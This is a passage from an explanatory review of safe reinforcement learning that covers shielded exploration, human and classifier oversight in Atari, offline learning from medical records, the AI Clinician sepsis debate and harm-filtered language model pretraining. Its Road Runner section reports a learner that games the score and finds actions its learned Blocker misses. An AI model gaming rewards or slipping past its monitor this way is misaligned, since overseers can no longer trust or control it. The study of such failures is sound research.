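All four tasks suit the method because an action affects the reading smoothly and within a few steps, and usually only one wall is close enough to matter. Dalal and colleagues also left a margin. In the ball tasks, the layer began correcting actions when the ball was still a tenth of the safe region's width from the real boundary. They acknowledge that an action may have long-term consequences that a one-step correction can't prevent. A dose that damages the kidneys a month later would be an example.

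### Learning from violations that never happened

If a safety layer or monitor blocks every dangerous action, the model never learns which actions are dangerous and may take them once the protection is removed. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with an algorithm called S-3PO, which penalizes the model for violations that would have happened without the protection.

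The designers first define a danger score $\phi$, based for example on the distance to the nearest obstacle and how quickly the robot is approaching it. A score of zero or less is safe. Before each action, the monitor runs the action through a model $f$ of how the robot moves. If the resulting score is too high, the monitor substitutes the closest action that keeps it low. The learner then receives an *imaginary cost* of

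$$\Delta\phi = \phi\big(f(s,a)\big) - \phi\big(f(s,a^*)\big)$$

where $a$ is the action it proposed and $a^*$ the action that the monitor allowed. If the proposed action would have led to a score of 3 and the substitute leads to −1, the imaginary cost is 4. The learner trains to keep the highest imaginary cost in an episode at zero or below. It can therefore learn that an action is dangerous, and roughly how dangerous, without anyone ever taking that action.

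Sun and colleagues tested S-3PO on nine navigation tasks with four simulated robots, mostly for six million steps each. They aimed for zero violations at every step, whereas the zero-violation theorems in the previous section cover only the average. In the last round of training, the average cost per episode was zero on seven tasks and 0.0001 for a swimming robot. On the simplest task, the monitor corrected about 3% of the learner's actions, compared with 27% for a learner that had the same monitor but no imaginary cost. But S-3PO earned a lower reward, 2.29 compared with 2.57 for a learner with no safety measures.

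The exception was a two-legged walking robot, whose training cost in the last round was still 0.27 per episode, slightly more than the 0.24 of the learner with no safety measures. Averaged over all of training, its cost was about a third of the other learner's, so the method did help, but this is far from the "zero training violations" in the abstract. A likely reason is that the proof behind the monitor assumes a vehicle that can always accelerate and turn as required, which a two-legged robot can't do. The proof also assumes very short time steps and no more than one dangerous obstacle at a time.

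Some of the zeros may not be exact, because the tables round average costs to four decimal places. Over six million steps, an average listed as 0.0000 could include up to 300 steps in contact with a pillar. For the task with eight pillars, the tables list an average of 0.0002, or about 1,200 steps in contact. They list the same figure for training with the monitor and for testing without it, so all of these contacts may have happened in the tests.

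The strongest assumption is that the model $f$ predicts the robot's movements exactly. With an exact model, though, the learner could practice entirely inside the model and harm nobody. The monitor matters most when the learner has to practice in the real world, where no model is exact. Sun and colleagues leave inexact models to later work. They also suggest that designers could use a detailed model during training and do without it afterwards, which helps if the model needs too much computing power to run in every robot.

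Other methods look several steps ahead before they allow an action. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) note in *SB-TRPO* that these methods also typically need accurate models and can take a lot of computation. A dosing assistant with an accurate model of patients could use any of them. For a new drug, however, building that model would require the knowledge the assistant is supposed to acquire.

### How much violation current methods need

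Wagner and colleagues study learners that have no such model and learn about danger only from the costs they incur. They set the cost limit to zero for every method because they consider any catastrophic failure unacceptable. Many researchers using the same set of tasks, Safety Gymnasium, allow a cost of 25 per episode.

Their paper concerns the safety of the finished policy. It assumes training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting, and explicitly excludes safe exploration. The results are still informative about training, because the costs come from the last 50 episodes of training runs. After 20 million steps of practice, one might expect hardly any violations.

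The table compares the SB-TRPO algorithm with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older method that prioritizes reducing cost whenever it exceeds the limit. A violation-free episode has no cost at all.

| Task | SB-TRPO: violation-free episodes | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: violation-free episodes | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.43 | 77% | −1.6 |
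| Car Push | 71% | 0.53 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 49 | 99% | −3.8 |

On the two Goal tasks, a robot has to reach a series of targets among many hazards. SB-TRPO learned to do this, but about a third of its episodes at the end of training still included a violation. CPO had fewer violations, but its reward was negative. None of the eleven methods compared came close to perfect safety on the Push and Goal tasks.

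Wagner and colleagues explain CPO's failure with a small example, which can be restated in medical terms. Suppose drug X does nothing by itself but prepares the patient for a second drug, either Y, a cure, or Z, a poison. At first, the learner chooses between Y and Z at random. CPO reduces harm in the quickest way, which is to stop giving X. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO will never give X more often than it did at the start, even though always following X with Y would be perfectly safe and cure everyone.

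SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only part of the greatest possible reduction in cost, 75% in the experiments, so the learner can use some of each update to learn that Y is better than Z. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite world with exact calculations, it ends up with the lowest possible cost and the best reward compatible with that cost. But while it learns, some patients get X followed by Z, which is acceptable in a simulator but is what a safe learner should avoid on a ward.

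An appendix to the paper estimates how much violation per episode is needed for learning to progress. The estimates are about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the Circle and Velocity tasks, and they depend on the algorithm and the network's design as well as the task. The paper reports no experiment that lowered violations step by step until learning stopped, and the estimates are close to the amounts SB-TRPO itself still incurred (18, 8 and less than 1). They are therefore better evidence of what current model-free methods incur than of what any learner would need. Dalal and colleagues' spaceship agents learned well without violations in the main training, though on simpler tasks and after a phase of random practice.

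When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit on violations for the other methods from 0 to 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly while safety clearly fell. A limit of zero also causes a problem for the Lagrangian method. The method lowers its penalty on harm only when measured harm is below the limit, and measured harm can't be below zero. The penalty can therefore only rise, and the result depends heavily on the penalty's starting value.

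An average cost also doesn't show whether violations were brief or prolonged. A robot with a cost of 18 may have brushed against many hazards or stayed inside one for a long time. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a measure based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, which distinguishes these cases. For a patient, ten hours in a row above the toxic level can be very different from one hour on each of ten days.

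### A person who blocks dangerous moves

In Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the learner's knowledge of danger came from a person, rather than from a formula, a model or its own violations as in the experiments above. One of two team members watched a new learner play, with the game slowed down to allow time to react. Whenever the learner chose a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it, substituted a safe one and gave the learner a penalty.

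Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues declared one event in each game to be so. In the table-tennis game Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. They chose these events because an overseer could prevent them at the last moment without being good at the game. A player often loses a point in Pong because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer who blocks only the last move can't prevent that loss.

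The human overseer stopped after about four and a half hours. The team then trained an image classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set a fairly low threshold for blocking an action, because a missed catastrophe was worse than an unnecessary block. The Blocker supervised the learner for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, the learners in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still became good players. The Pong Blocker also worked for other kinds of learner, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

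The Blocker needed examples of dangerous actions. In Pong, it got them from 120 attempted catastrophic moves that the overseer stopped, so the examples didn't have to come from real catastrophes. For an established drug, a doctor who vetoed the assistant's overdoses could provide the same kind of examples without harming a patient, as long as the doctor recognised every overdose before the patient received it.

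Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a learner could avoid catastrophes without the Blocker. They had a person oversee it at first, then stopped blocking and relied on penalties for catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than any score the learner could earn. The learner mostly avoided the forbidden actions but never stopped taking them entirely.

To find out why, they measured how often a learner that had mastered Pong still tried to enter the forbidden zone. It tried in about one episode in 100. The rate fell to 0.3 in 100 when they switched off further learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices. Removing only the randomness did not help. While the learner was still training, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Lipton and colleagues found the same forgetting on their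 hill. Later training can erase what a learner has learned from penalties, but it does not remove a Blocker.

### The game where blocking failed

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects birdseed for points. Losing a life at the right moment makes the player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. Learning agents learn to lose lives this way to score more points.

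An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of the trick, and deaths stayed rare until the learner found another form after 16 million frames. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker had probably been trained on few examples like this, and it did not intervene. The death rate rose almost to the level of a learner with no oversight.

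The learner tried many actions at random, without representing the Blocker or planning to deceive it, and the reward reinforced the actions that the Blocker failed to stop. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that is right 99.99% of the time on ordinary play can therefore fail badly, because the learner will keep returning to the remaining 0.01% if doing so earns reward.

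The team then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames on which the Blocker had trained. The new Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 deaths per frame, a fiftieth of the 0.005 for a learner with no oversight. The learner still died about once every 10,000 frames. Removing 95% of the remaining deaths with 20 minutes of work is encouraging. But a few wrong labels had caused so many deaths, and the team noticed them only after the learner had exploited them.

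### The hours a human overseer would need

Even a perfect overseer has limited time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

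The total was this low because the new learner kept trying to enter the zone. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the learner had avoided the zone that reliably from the beginning, the overseer would have needed about 110 days of watching without a break to collect the same 120 examples. Making a learner completely safe by this method therefore takes much more of the overseer's time when the learner is already fairly safe.

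Their second estimate concerns Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off ledges. A learning algorithm of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Watching that many frames would have taken a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale to such games, let alone to more varied worlds.

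They suggest several ways to save time. The overseer could take breaks while the learner is in familiar places and return when it approaches a new room. Algorithms that ask a mentor about unfamiliar cases use the same idea and have the same weakness, because the program that decides when to call for help must never miss a new danger. The learner could also seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them. More capable learners that need fewer frames would reduce the overseer's waiting, but they would also stop making mistakes sooner and leave the Blocker with fewer examples.

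### Labelling behaviour that nobody has tried

An overseer who waits for the learner to do something dangerous may wait a long time. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the program invent dangerous situations and show them to a person. Their method, ReQueST, has three stages:

1. The program gathers records of how the environment responds to actions, and uses them to train a model that can generate imagined sequences of events.
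2. It generates sequences, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels.
3. A planning program uses the model and the predicted labels to choose actions in the real environment.

In the second stage, the program looks for four kinds of sequence: those on which its networks disagree, those it predicts the user will like, those it predicts the user will find unsafe, and those unlike anything the user has labelled. The sequences it predicts the user will like help catch errors. If the program has wrongly learned that driving through a hedge is good, it will soon show the user a sequence in which a car does this, and the user can correct it before any real car moves.

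Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a two-dimensional map with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. In training, the learner started in the lower left corner and had little reason to go near the trap. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. The comparison learners received labels only for states they visited in training.

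ReQueST learned to recognise all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. The other learners did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time. These agents had behaved safely in training only because they had never been near the danger. A learner can therefore have a clean training record without having learned anything about a hazard, as might an assistant that has only treated healthy adults.

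This experiment supports the central claim that a learner can learn about a danger without encountering it. But the map was designed to make the difference between methods as clear as possible, each method had only three runs, and the user was a program that always gave the correct label. Real people make mistakes and can label only the dangers they recognise. For example, if the learner generated a hypothetical patient on 40 mg of a new drug, a doctor might not know whether to label that unsafe.

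The program also needs a way to generate the imagined situations. In the map task, it had to be able to request feedback on any point, including points that the learner could not reach from its starting corner, in order to succeed. Generating such points is easy because each one consists of two coordinates. In a car-racing game where each situation was an image, the method worked best when the program kept to sequences that were possible according to its model. In a test with handwritten digits, the program had labels only for the digits 5 to 9 and had to generate useful examples of 0 to 4. It could do this because its image model had already been trained on all ten digits.

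The first stage can be dangerous too, because Reddy and colleagues collected the data for their model with random actions, which they acknowledge may lead to unsafe states. They point out that the same model can serve many later tasks, so the risk need not be repeated for each one, but this doesn't undo irreparable harm. They also suggest using safe demonstrations by experts and records of past failures. Using only safe demonstrations would remove the harm from the first stage, but the model would then have to generate dangerous situations from data that contain none.

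### What a simulator leaves out

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the hazards were because they had placed or chosen them. The robots in Sun and colleagues' tasks even have a separate distance sensor for each type of object, such as hazards and pillars. A dosing assistant has no such sensor for an undiscovered side effect. Grapefruit juice, for example, raises the level of some drugs in the blood, but a simulation won't include that effect unless a programmer has thought to add it.

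Saunders and colleagues argue that nobody can accurately simulate how people change their behaviour in response to an AI system, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. For example, nurses who find that a dosing assistant is usually right may stop checking its suggestions. A simulation in which the nurses always check would make the assistant look safer than it is.

A low violation rate is also hard to rule out by counting violations in simulated episodes. A standard run in Sun and colleagues' experiments has about 6,000 episodes. If a method completed 6,000 independent episodes without a violation, and its behaviour stayed the same throughout, one could be 95% confident that its violation rate was below 1 in 2,000. Even if the simulator were perfect, that would still allow for up to 50 violations in a hospital with 100,000 patients. Running more simulated episodes could easily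 lower this limit, but would not test for hazards missing from the simulator.

Failures in a simulator are more informative than successes. If a learner keeps falling off a one-dimensional hill, its designers have good reason not to let it drive a car. The Road Runner learner had a weakness that could affect any learned safeguard. Researchers found both problems without hurting anyone. Anyone who defends a method after such a failure has to explain why the real world would be easier.

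Success in a simulator mainly shows that a method can use knowledge of danger that it already has. Saunders and colleagues expected that learners that build a model of the world might also learn from experience in safe places which actions are catastrophic. They compared this to chemists, who know to avoid certain chemicals even if no human has ever been exposed to them. Chemists can do this because there are records of how similar substances behave.

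## Studies of learning from recorded data

In offline learning, a program learns its policy from a fixed record of past actions and their results. It takes no action of its own until training is over, so the training itself harms nobody. But a policy trained on medical records can still choose a fatal dose for its first patient, because the records cover only the doses that people actually received.

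### Why an untried dose can look best

Each entry in the record lists a patient's state, the treatment a doctor chose, the reward that followed and the patient's next state. A standard learner such as a deep Q-network uses these entries as follows:

1. A neural network estimates the future reward of every treatment in every state.
2. For each entry, the program calculates a target, which is the recorded reward plus the network's highest estimate for any treatment in the next state.
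3. It adjusts the network so that the estimate for the recorded treatment moves towards the target.
4. After many passes through the record, the policy chooses the treatment with the highest estimate in each state.

The second and fourth steps compare all treatments, including those that no doctor in the record ever chose. The network produces an estimate for these too, but no entry ever corrects it. Suppose a hospital has the following records of three doses:

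| Dose | Patients in the record | Network's estimate | True average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Many | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | Many | 5 | 5 |
| High | None | 7 | −100 |

Outcomes improved from the low dose to the middle one, so 7 is a plausible guess for the high dose. The policy picks the dose with the highest value among 4, 5 and 7, so it gives every patient the high dose.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. A learner that can act corrects such an error by trying the overrated action and observing the result, which in this case is a patient's death. An offline learner avoids that death during training but still has the error when it is used on the ward.

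Taking a maximum also favours guesses that are too high. Suppose there are 22 untried treatments, all truly worth 0, and the network's guesses for them vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3. The highest guess will be about 5.7 on average, which is higher than the well-recorded 5. The second step then spreads the error, because any treatment that leads to a state with an overrated option becomes overrated too.

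A few entries may not prevent this. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) reports a concern about severely ill patients, for whom the usual treatments have consistently low rewards while rarer ones can have high but noisy reward estimates. If only three such patients received an unusual dose and all three happened to survive, that dose would look better than any of the usual treatments.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested learning from recorded data on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. One learner controlled the robot, while a second, offline learner trained on the first one's data without acting. Both used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the offline learner did much worse in every trial. Training it on a million recorded steps by an already trained expert didn't help either. It soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, because it overestimated their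 value.

### Keeping the policy near the record

The most direct remedy is to allow only actions that resemble those in the record. Fujimoto and colleagues' *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) does this with a network that learns which actions are likely in each state and proposes some of them. The program may adjust the proposals slightly, then chooses the one with the highest estimated value. For the three doses, it would never propose the high dose and would choose the middle one. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a finite world where each action always has the same result, a simple version of the method does at least as well as the recorded policy from any state in the record.

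A second remedy is to make the estimates pessimistic. If the program subtracts 1 from each well-recorded estimate and 20 from the estimate for the high dose, the values become 3, 4 and −13, and it chooses the middle dose. *Conservative Q-learning* works without an explicit margin of error. As *Data Valuation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, training lowers the values of actions that the current policy prefers and raises the values of recorded actions. The program then rejects the high dose because nobody has recorded it. Like the Golden Handcuffs agent, it can't distinguish beneficial untried actions from harmful ones.

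The designers can also train a separate network to estimate harm, as in constrained optimisation, and reject actions whose estimated harm is too high. This isn't enough by itself, because the network can wrongly estimate that an untried dose is harmless, so its estimates must be pessimistic too.

These remedies can produce very different results in simulated driving. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares several methods under a limit of 10 on the cost of each episode. BCQ with a Lagrangian multiplier drove well, but its average cost was about 44. The recorded drivers had sometimes been unsafe, so staying close to their behavior did not guarantee safety. A method with pessimistic cost estimates kept the average cost near 1, but its reward was slightly negative, which means it had hardly learned to drive.

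### States that are already lost

Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, is designed to detect danger before a violation occurs. For example, a car one metre from a wall at full speed has not yet hit anything, but no steering can prevent a crash. Wang and Zhang call a state *viable* if some course of action from there avoids violations forever.

It finds these states by elimination. At first, every state without a violation counts as viable. In each round, the program looks at the recorded actions and drops states from which there is little or no evidence of a safe step to a state still on the list. The first round removes states one step from an unavoidable crash, the second removes those two steps away, and so on. If $K_k$ is the set left after $k$ rounds, the exact version of the rule is

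$$K_{k+1} = K_k \cap \{s : \text{some action from } s \text{ leads to } K_k \text{ with certainty}\}$$

A network learns to approximate these sets from the record, and a second pair of networks scores single actions. The policy imitates the best-scoring recorded runs whose cost was at most 10. It carries out its preferred action if the safety score is at least 0.99. Otherwise, it compares that action with nine variants and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. That action doesn't have to pass the safety check, so the program may act even when none of the ten would pass.

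Wang and Zhang first tried MoViL on a simulated car near a round obstacle, where they could calculate the viable states independently. The set it learned from 200,000 recorded steps overlapped 99.3% with the calculated one, and it misclassified 0.42% of the nonviable states as viable. They then tested it on 17 tasks with robots and simulated traffic, and it met the cost limit on all of them. Its average cost per episode was about 0.4 on the robot tasks and 0.3 in traffic. These results are very good by the standards of the field, but the method's stated goal is zero cost, and it still caused some violations on most tasks.

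The theorem on learning from records makes two strong assumptions: each action always has the same result in the same state, and the record includes the safe actions often enough. Neither holds reliably in a hospital, where the same dose can cure one patient but not another, and where doctors may almost never try the one safe option for an unusual patient. In the experiments, the knowledge of harm came from violations recorded in a simulator, so nobody was hurt.

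### Harm to particular patients

A policy that improves the average outcome can still make some patients worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) illustrates this with four imaginary patients, each with two treatment decisions. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Operating only the first time gives a total of 29 and halves the rate of harm.

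Like Richens and colleagues, they count a patient as harmed if a reference treatment would have led to a better outcome. For each recorded treatment, the program estimates the rate of such harm, multiplies it by a penalty $\beta$, and subtracts the result from the recorded outcome. It then learns from the adjusted record in the usual way.

Estimating the harm rate is difficult because no patient receives both treatments at once. Let treatment 1 have an average outcome of $r_1$ with standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and the reference treatment an average of $r_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

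$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_0 - r_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. For the middle and low doses above, with averages of 5 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, the middle dose harms 24% of patients if $\rho=0$ and 16% if $\rho=0.5$. It harms nobody if $\rho=1$, and 31% if $\rho=-1$. All of these fit the same record equally well. Li, Wu and Shi acknowledge that the data cannot determine $\rho$ and advise trying a range of values. They also assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which the data can't confirm either.

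The paper applies the method to HIV treatment. It calls the data real-world, but the 8,916 patients are synthetic. A policy that ignored harm reached an average outcome of 6.06 with a harm rate of 27%. With $\beta=5$ and $\rho=0$, the harm-aware policy reached an average outcome of 5.11 with a harm rate of 8%. Both did better than the recorded treatment, which had an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%. These figures depend on the same harm model that the method uses for training, so they would not reveal an error in that model. The method also penalizes harm without forbidding it, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the penalty.

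### Testing a policy before anyone follows it

Instead of trusting the training method, a hospital can test the finished policy on records that the learner has not seen. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues built a safety test of this kind into the learning algorithm in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They named such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines the unwanted behaviour, for instance a harm rate above 1%, and chooses an acceptable probability of error $\delta$. The algorithm must then satisfy

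$$\Pr\big(\text{it returns a policy that breaks the limit}\big) \le \delta$$

The algorithm splits the record into two parts. It uses the first to find a promising candidate policy and the second to calculate a cautious upper bound on that policy's harm rate. If the bound is below the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. If not, it reports that it found no solution, and the hospital continues as before.

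The simplest bound of this kind is the *rule of three*. If a dose harms each patient with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of $n$ patients came to harm, one can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about $3/n$. With a limit of 1%, a candidate dose passes if 600 test patients received it and none came to harm, because the bound is 0.5%. With only 200 unharmed patients, the bound is 1.5%, so the algorithm rejects the dose even if it is perfectly safe.

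Under the rule, bounding the rate of harm at one in a million takes about three million harmless trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them is harmful. Other knowledge, such as a well-understood drug mechanism, can justify more confidence than counting trials alone. Wang and Zhang tested each task in only 60 episodes, so a task with no observed violations could still have a true violation rate of up to 5%.

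The guarantee also assumes that designers use the test data only once. If they test 20 unsafe candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The test patients must also resemble future patients, which is a matter of judgment.

A policy that makes many decisions is harder to test, because few recorded patients will have received exactly the treatments it would have chosen. *Importance sampling* deals with this by giving each patient a weight:

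$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the recorded treatment in state $s_t$, and the fraction compares how likely the new policy and the doctor were to choose it. If the new policy always recommends a single treatment per state, one disagreement makes the whole weight zero. If it agrees with the doctors 70% of the time, then over 13 independent decisions only about 1% of patients will have received the recommended treatment every time, and the other 99% won't count towards the result.

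### The sepsis case

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its training data came from 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. Every four hours, the program assigned the patient to one of 750 states and suggested one of 25 treatments, which combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not.

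*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* summarises the finding that patients in the validation data were significantly less likely to die when their doctors' doses had matched the program's suggestions. This correlation doesn't show that the suggested doses helped.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three members of the AI Clinician team, studied similar policies on the same kind of sepsis data in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They plotted deaths against the gap between recommended and actual doses, and found the fewest deaths where the gap was smallest. Plots for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody showed the same pattern, and for vasopressors the three plots were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so any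 policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the treatment of patients who survived.

They also saw extrapolation error in practice. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, for which it had little data, above aggressive treatment.

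Importance sampling could not reliably catch such mistakes. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had received exactly what the learned policy recommended, and their stays were less than a third of the usual length. Even if all 25 had survived, the data would have been compatible with a death rate of up to 11%. One estimator ranked never treating anybody above every other policy, because it counted only patients well enough to need no treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoids such statistical evaluation for sepsis for a similar reason. A policy that withheld treatment from all critical patients would score very well, because doctors almost never do this and the calculation would therefore exclude those patients' deaths.

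The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first one on only 26% of treatments. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that learned sepsis policies can change considerably with the inputs, the length of the time steps, the reward and the random seed.

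Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the AI Clinician's published evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs outperformed the doctors in most of the 500 repetitions. They argued that the evaluation ignored the hard cases, because a program that treats those cases differently from the doctors is never graded on them. They also rebuilt the system from the published description and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment.

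Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They objected that the reconstruction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, and that one patient's case proves little. They said that the no-drug policy's score reflected only the healthiest patients, whereas the AI Clinician on average gave more vasopressors than doctors did. They had also restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation.

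The objections to the reconstruction are fair, and restricting the treatments is a sensible protection against extrapolation error. But even according to the reply, little can be inferred about which was right when the program and the doctors differ, and those are the only cases in which using the program would change anything. Komorowski and colleagues described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective testing.

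Much of the later work still used records. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) presented an "AI Clinician II" that beat both the doctors and the first version, again according to off-policy evaluation. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) restricted the choice of treatments further. For patients with severe organ failure, its policy stayed closer to the doctors' decisions than the comparison methods did.

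In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) supplemented the recorded data with the judgment of clinical experts, who defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the data, and the original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. Retraining it with a penalty for each hazard reduced the number to 18,929, which is 12% below the doctors' figure but leaves most of the hazardous recommendations in place. The software could have blocked every hazardous recommendation, since the experts had defined the conditions explicitly, but that might be too strict. Doctors had left very low blood pressure largely untreated in 54% of the recorded cases, and Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have tolerated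 it in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

Another experiment measured how the program's advice affected prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios. The review *From Protocols to Phenotypes* reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, with relatively little prospective use.

### Records with the harm left in, and records without it

An algorithm can learn about harm from recorded data only if the data include harm that someone has already suffered. In the AI Clinician's data, 22.5% of patients, or roughly 3,800 people, died. Most of them probably died of their illness despite treatment, and the data don't show which deaths a different dose would have prevented.

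If designers remove all harmful cases so that the learner never imitates them, the learner can no longer distinguish a dose that kills from one that nobody has tried. If the high dose had killed 50 patients and the designers deleted their files, the record would look exactly like the table at the beginning of this section, with no entries for the high dose and a guess of 7. In Reddy and colleagues' map experiment, learners that had seen only safe behaviour recognised none of the unsafe states. Developers who filter harmful text out of a language model's training data face a related problem.

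How much this matters depends on the method. MoViL learns from labels that distinguish safe continuations from unsafe ones. If the record contained no violations, every label would be "safe", and a network trained on them could classify any action as safe. BCQ would still avoid the high dose because it avoids anything unfamiliar, but it would also avoid an unfamiliar dose that was harmless and more effective. A learner with the 50 files could rule out the high dose specifically and be less cautious elsewhere.

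Designers could delete the files and keep a warning that the high dose is fatal. This protects patients equally well from that dose, and it may be the best choice if the files are private. But the warning still comes from the 50 deaths, and it contains less information than the files, which might have shown that the danger begins at a certain blood level or affects only patients with weak kidneys.

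For an established drug, there is a convincing argument that learning from past harm adds no new harm. The patients died before the learner existed, and ignoring their records would help nobody. Gottesman and colleagues go further and consider it unethical not to use data that could improve patients' health. They compare dismissing such records to telling a doctor to learn only from personal experience and never from colleagues.

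Learning from recorded data avoids new trials only during training. The first use of a new policy is a trial that can cause harm. Even if the policy uses only recorded treatments, it may give them in an order that no patient has received, or to patients from whom doctors withheld them for reasons missing from the records. Testing the policy on past records reduces this risk but does not remove it. Before using the policy, a hospital can also run it without acting on its recommendations and compare them with its doctors' decisions. This shows where the two disagree but not which is right. To find that out, some patients have to receive the treatment that the policy recommends.

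## Training studies of language models

A language model also starts as an offline learner, but its record consists of text instead of actions. During *pretraining*, it is trained on a large part of the public internet to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. This text includes many accounts of harm, but the model treats no patients and sends no messages while learning from it.

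A pretrained model can draw on the textbooks and case reports in its training data, knowledge that the learners in the impossibility proofs lacked. During the next stage, *post-training*, developers show the model good answers or score the answers it writes. The model may write thousands of dangerous sentences at this stage, but most of them aren't harmful trials because they reach nobody.

A language model can learn from written descriptions that a dose is fatal without giving it to anyone. For dangers that people have already described, this comes close to teaching a model to avoid harm without harmful trials. But some of those descriptions exist only because earlier patients died, and a model that has read about a danger may still not avoid it.

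### Removing harmful text or rewriting it

Developers often filter harmful text out of the pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps, using models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They filtered 600 billion tokens. Two automatic raters scored each text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted, so a harmful text passed the filter only if both raters scored it low.

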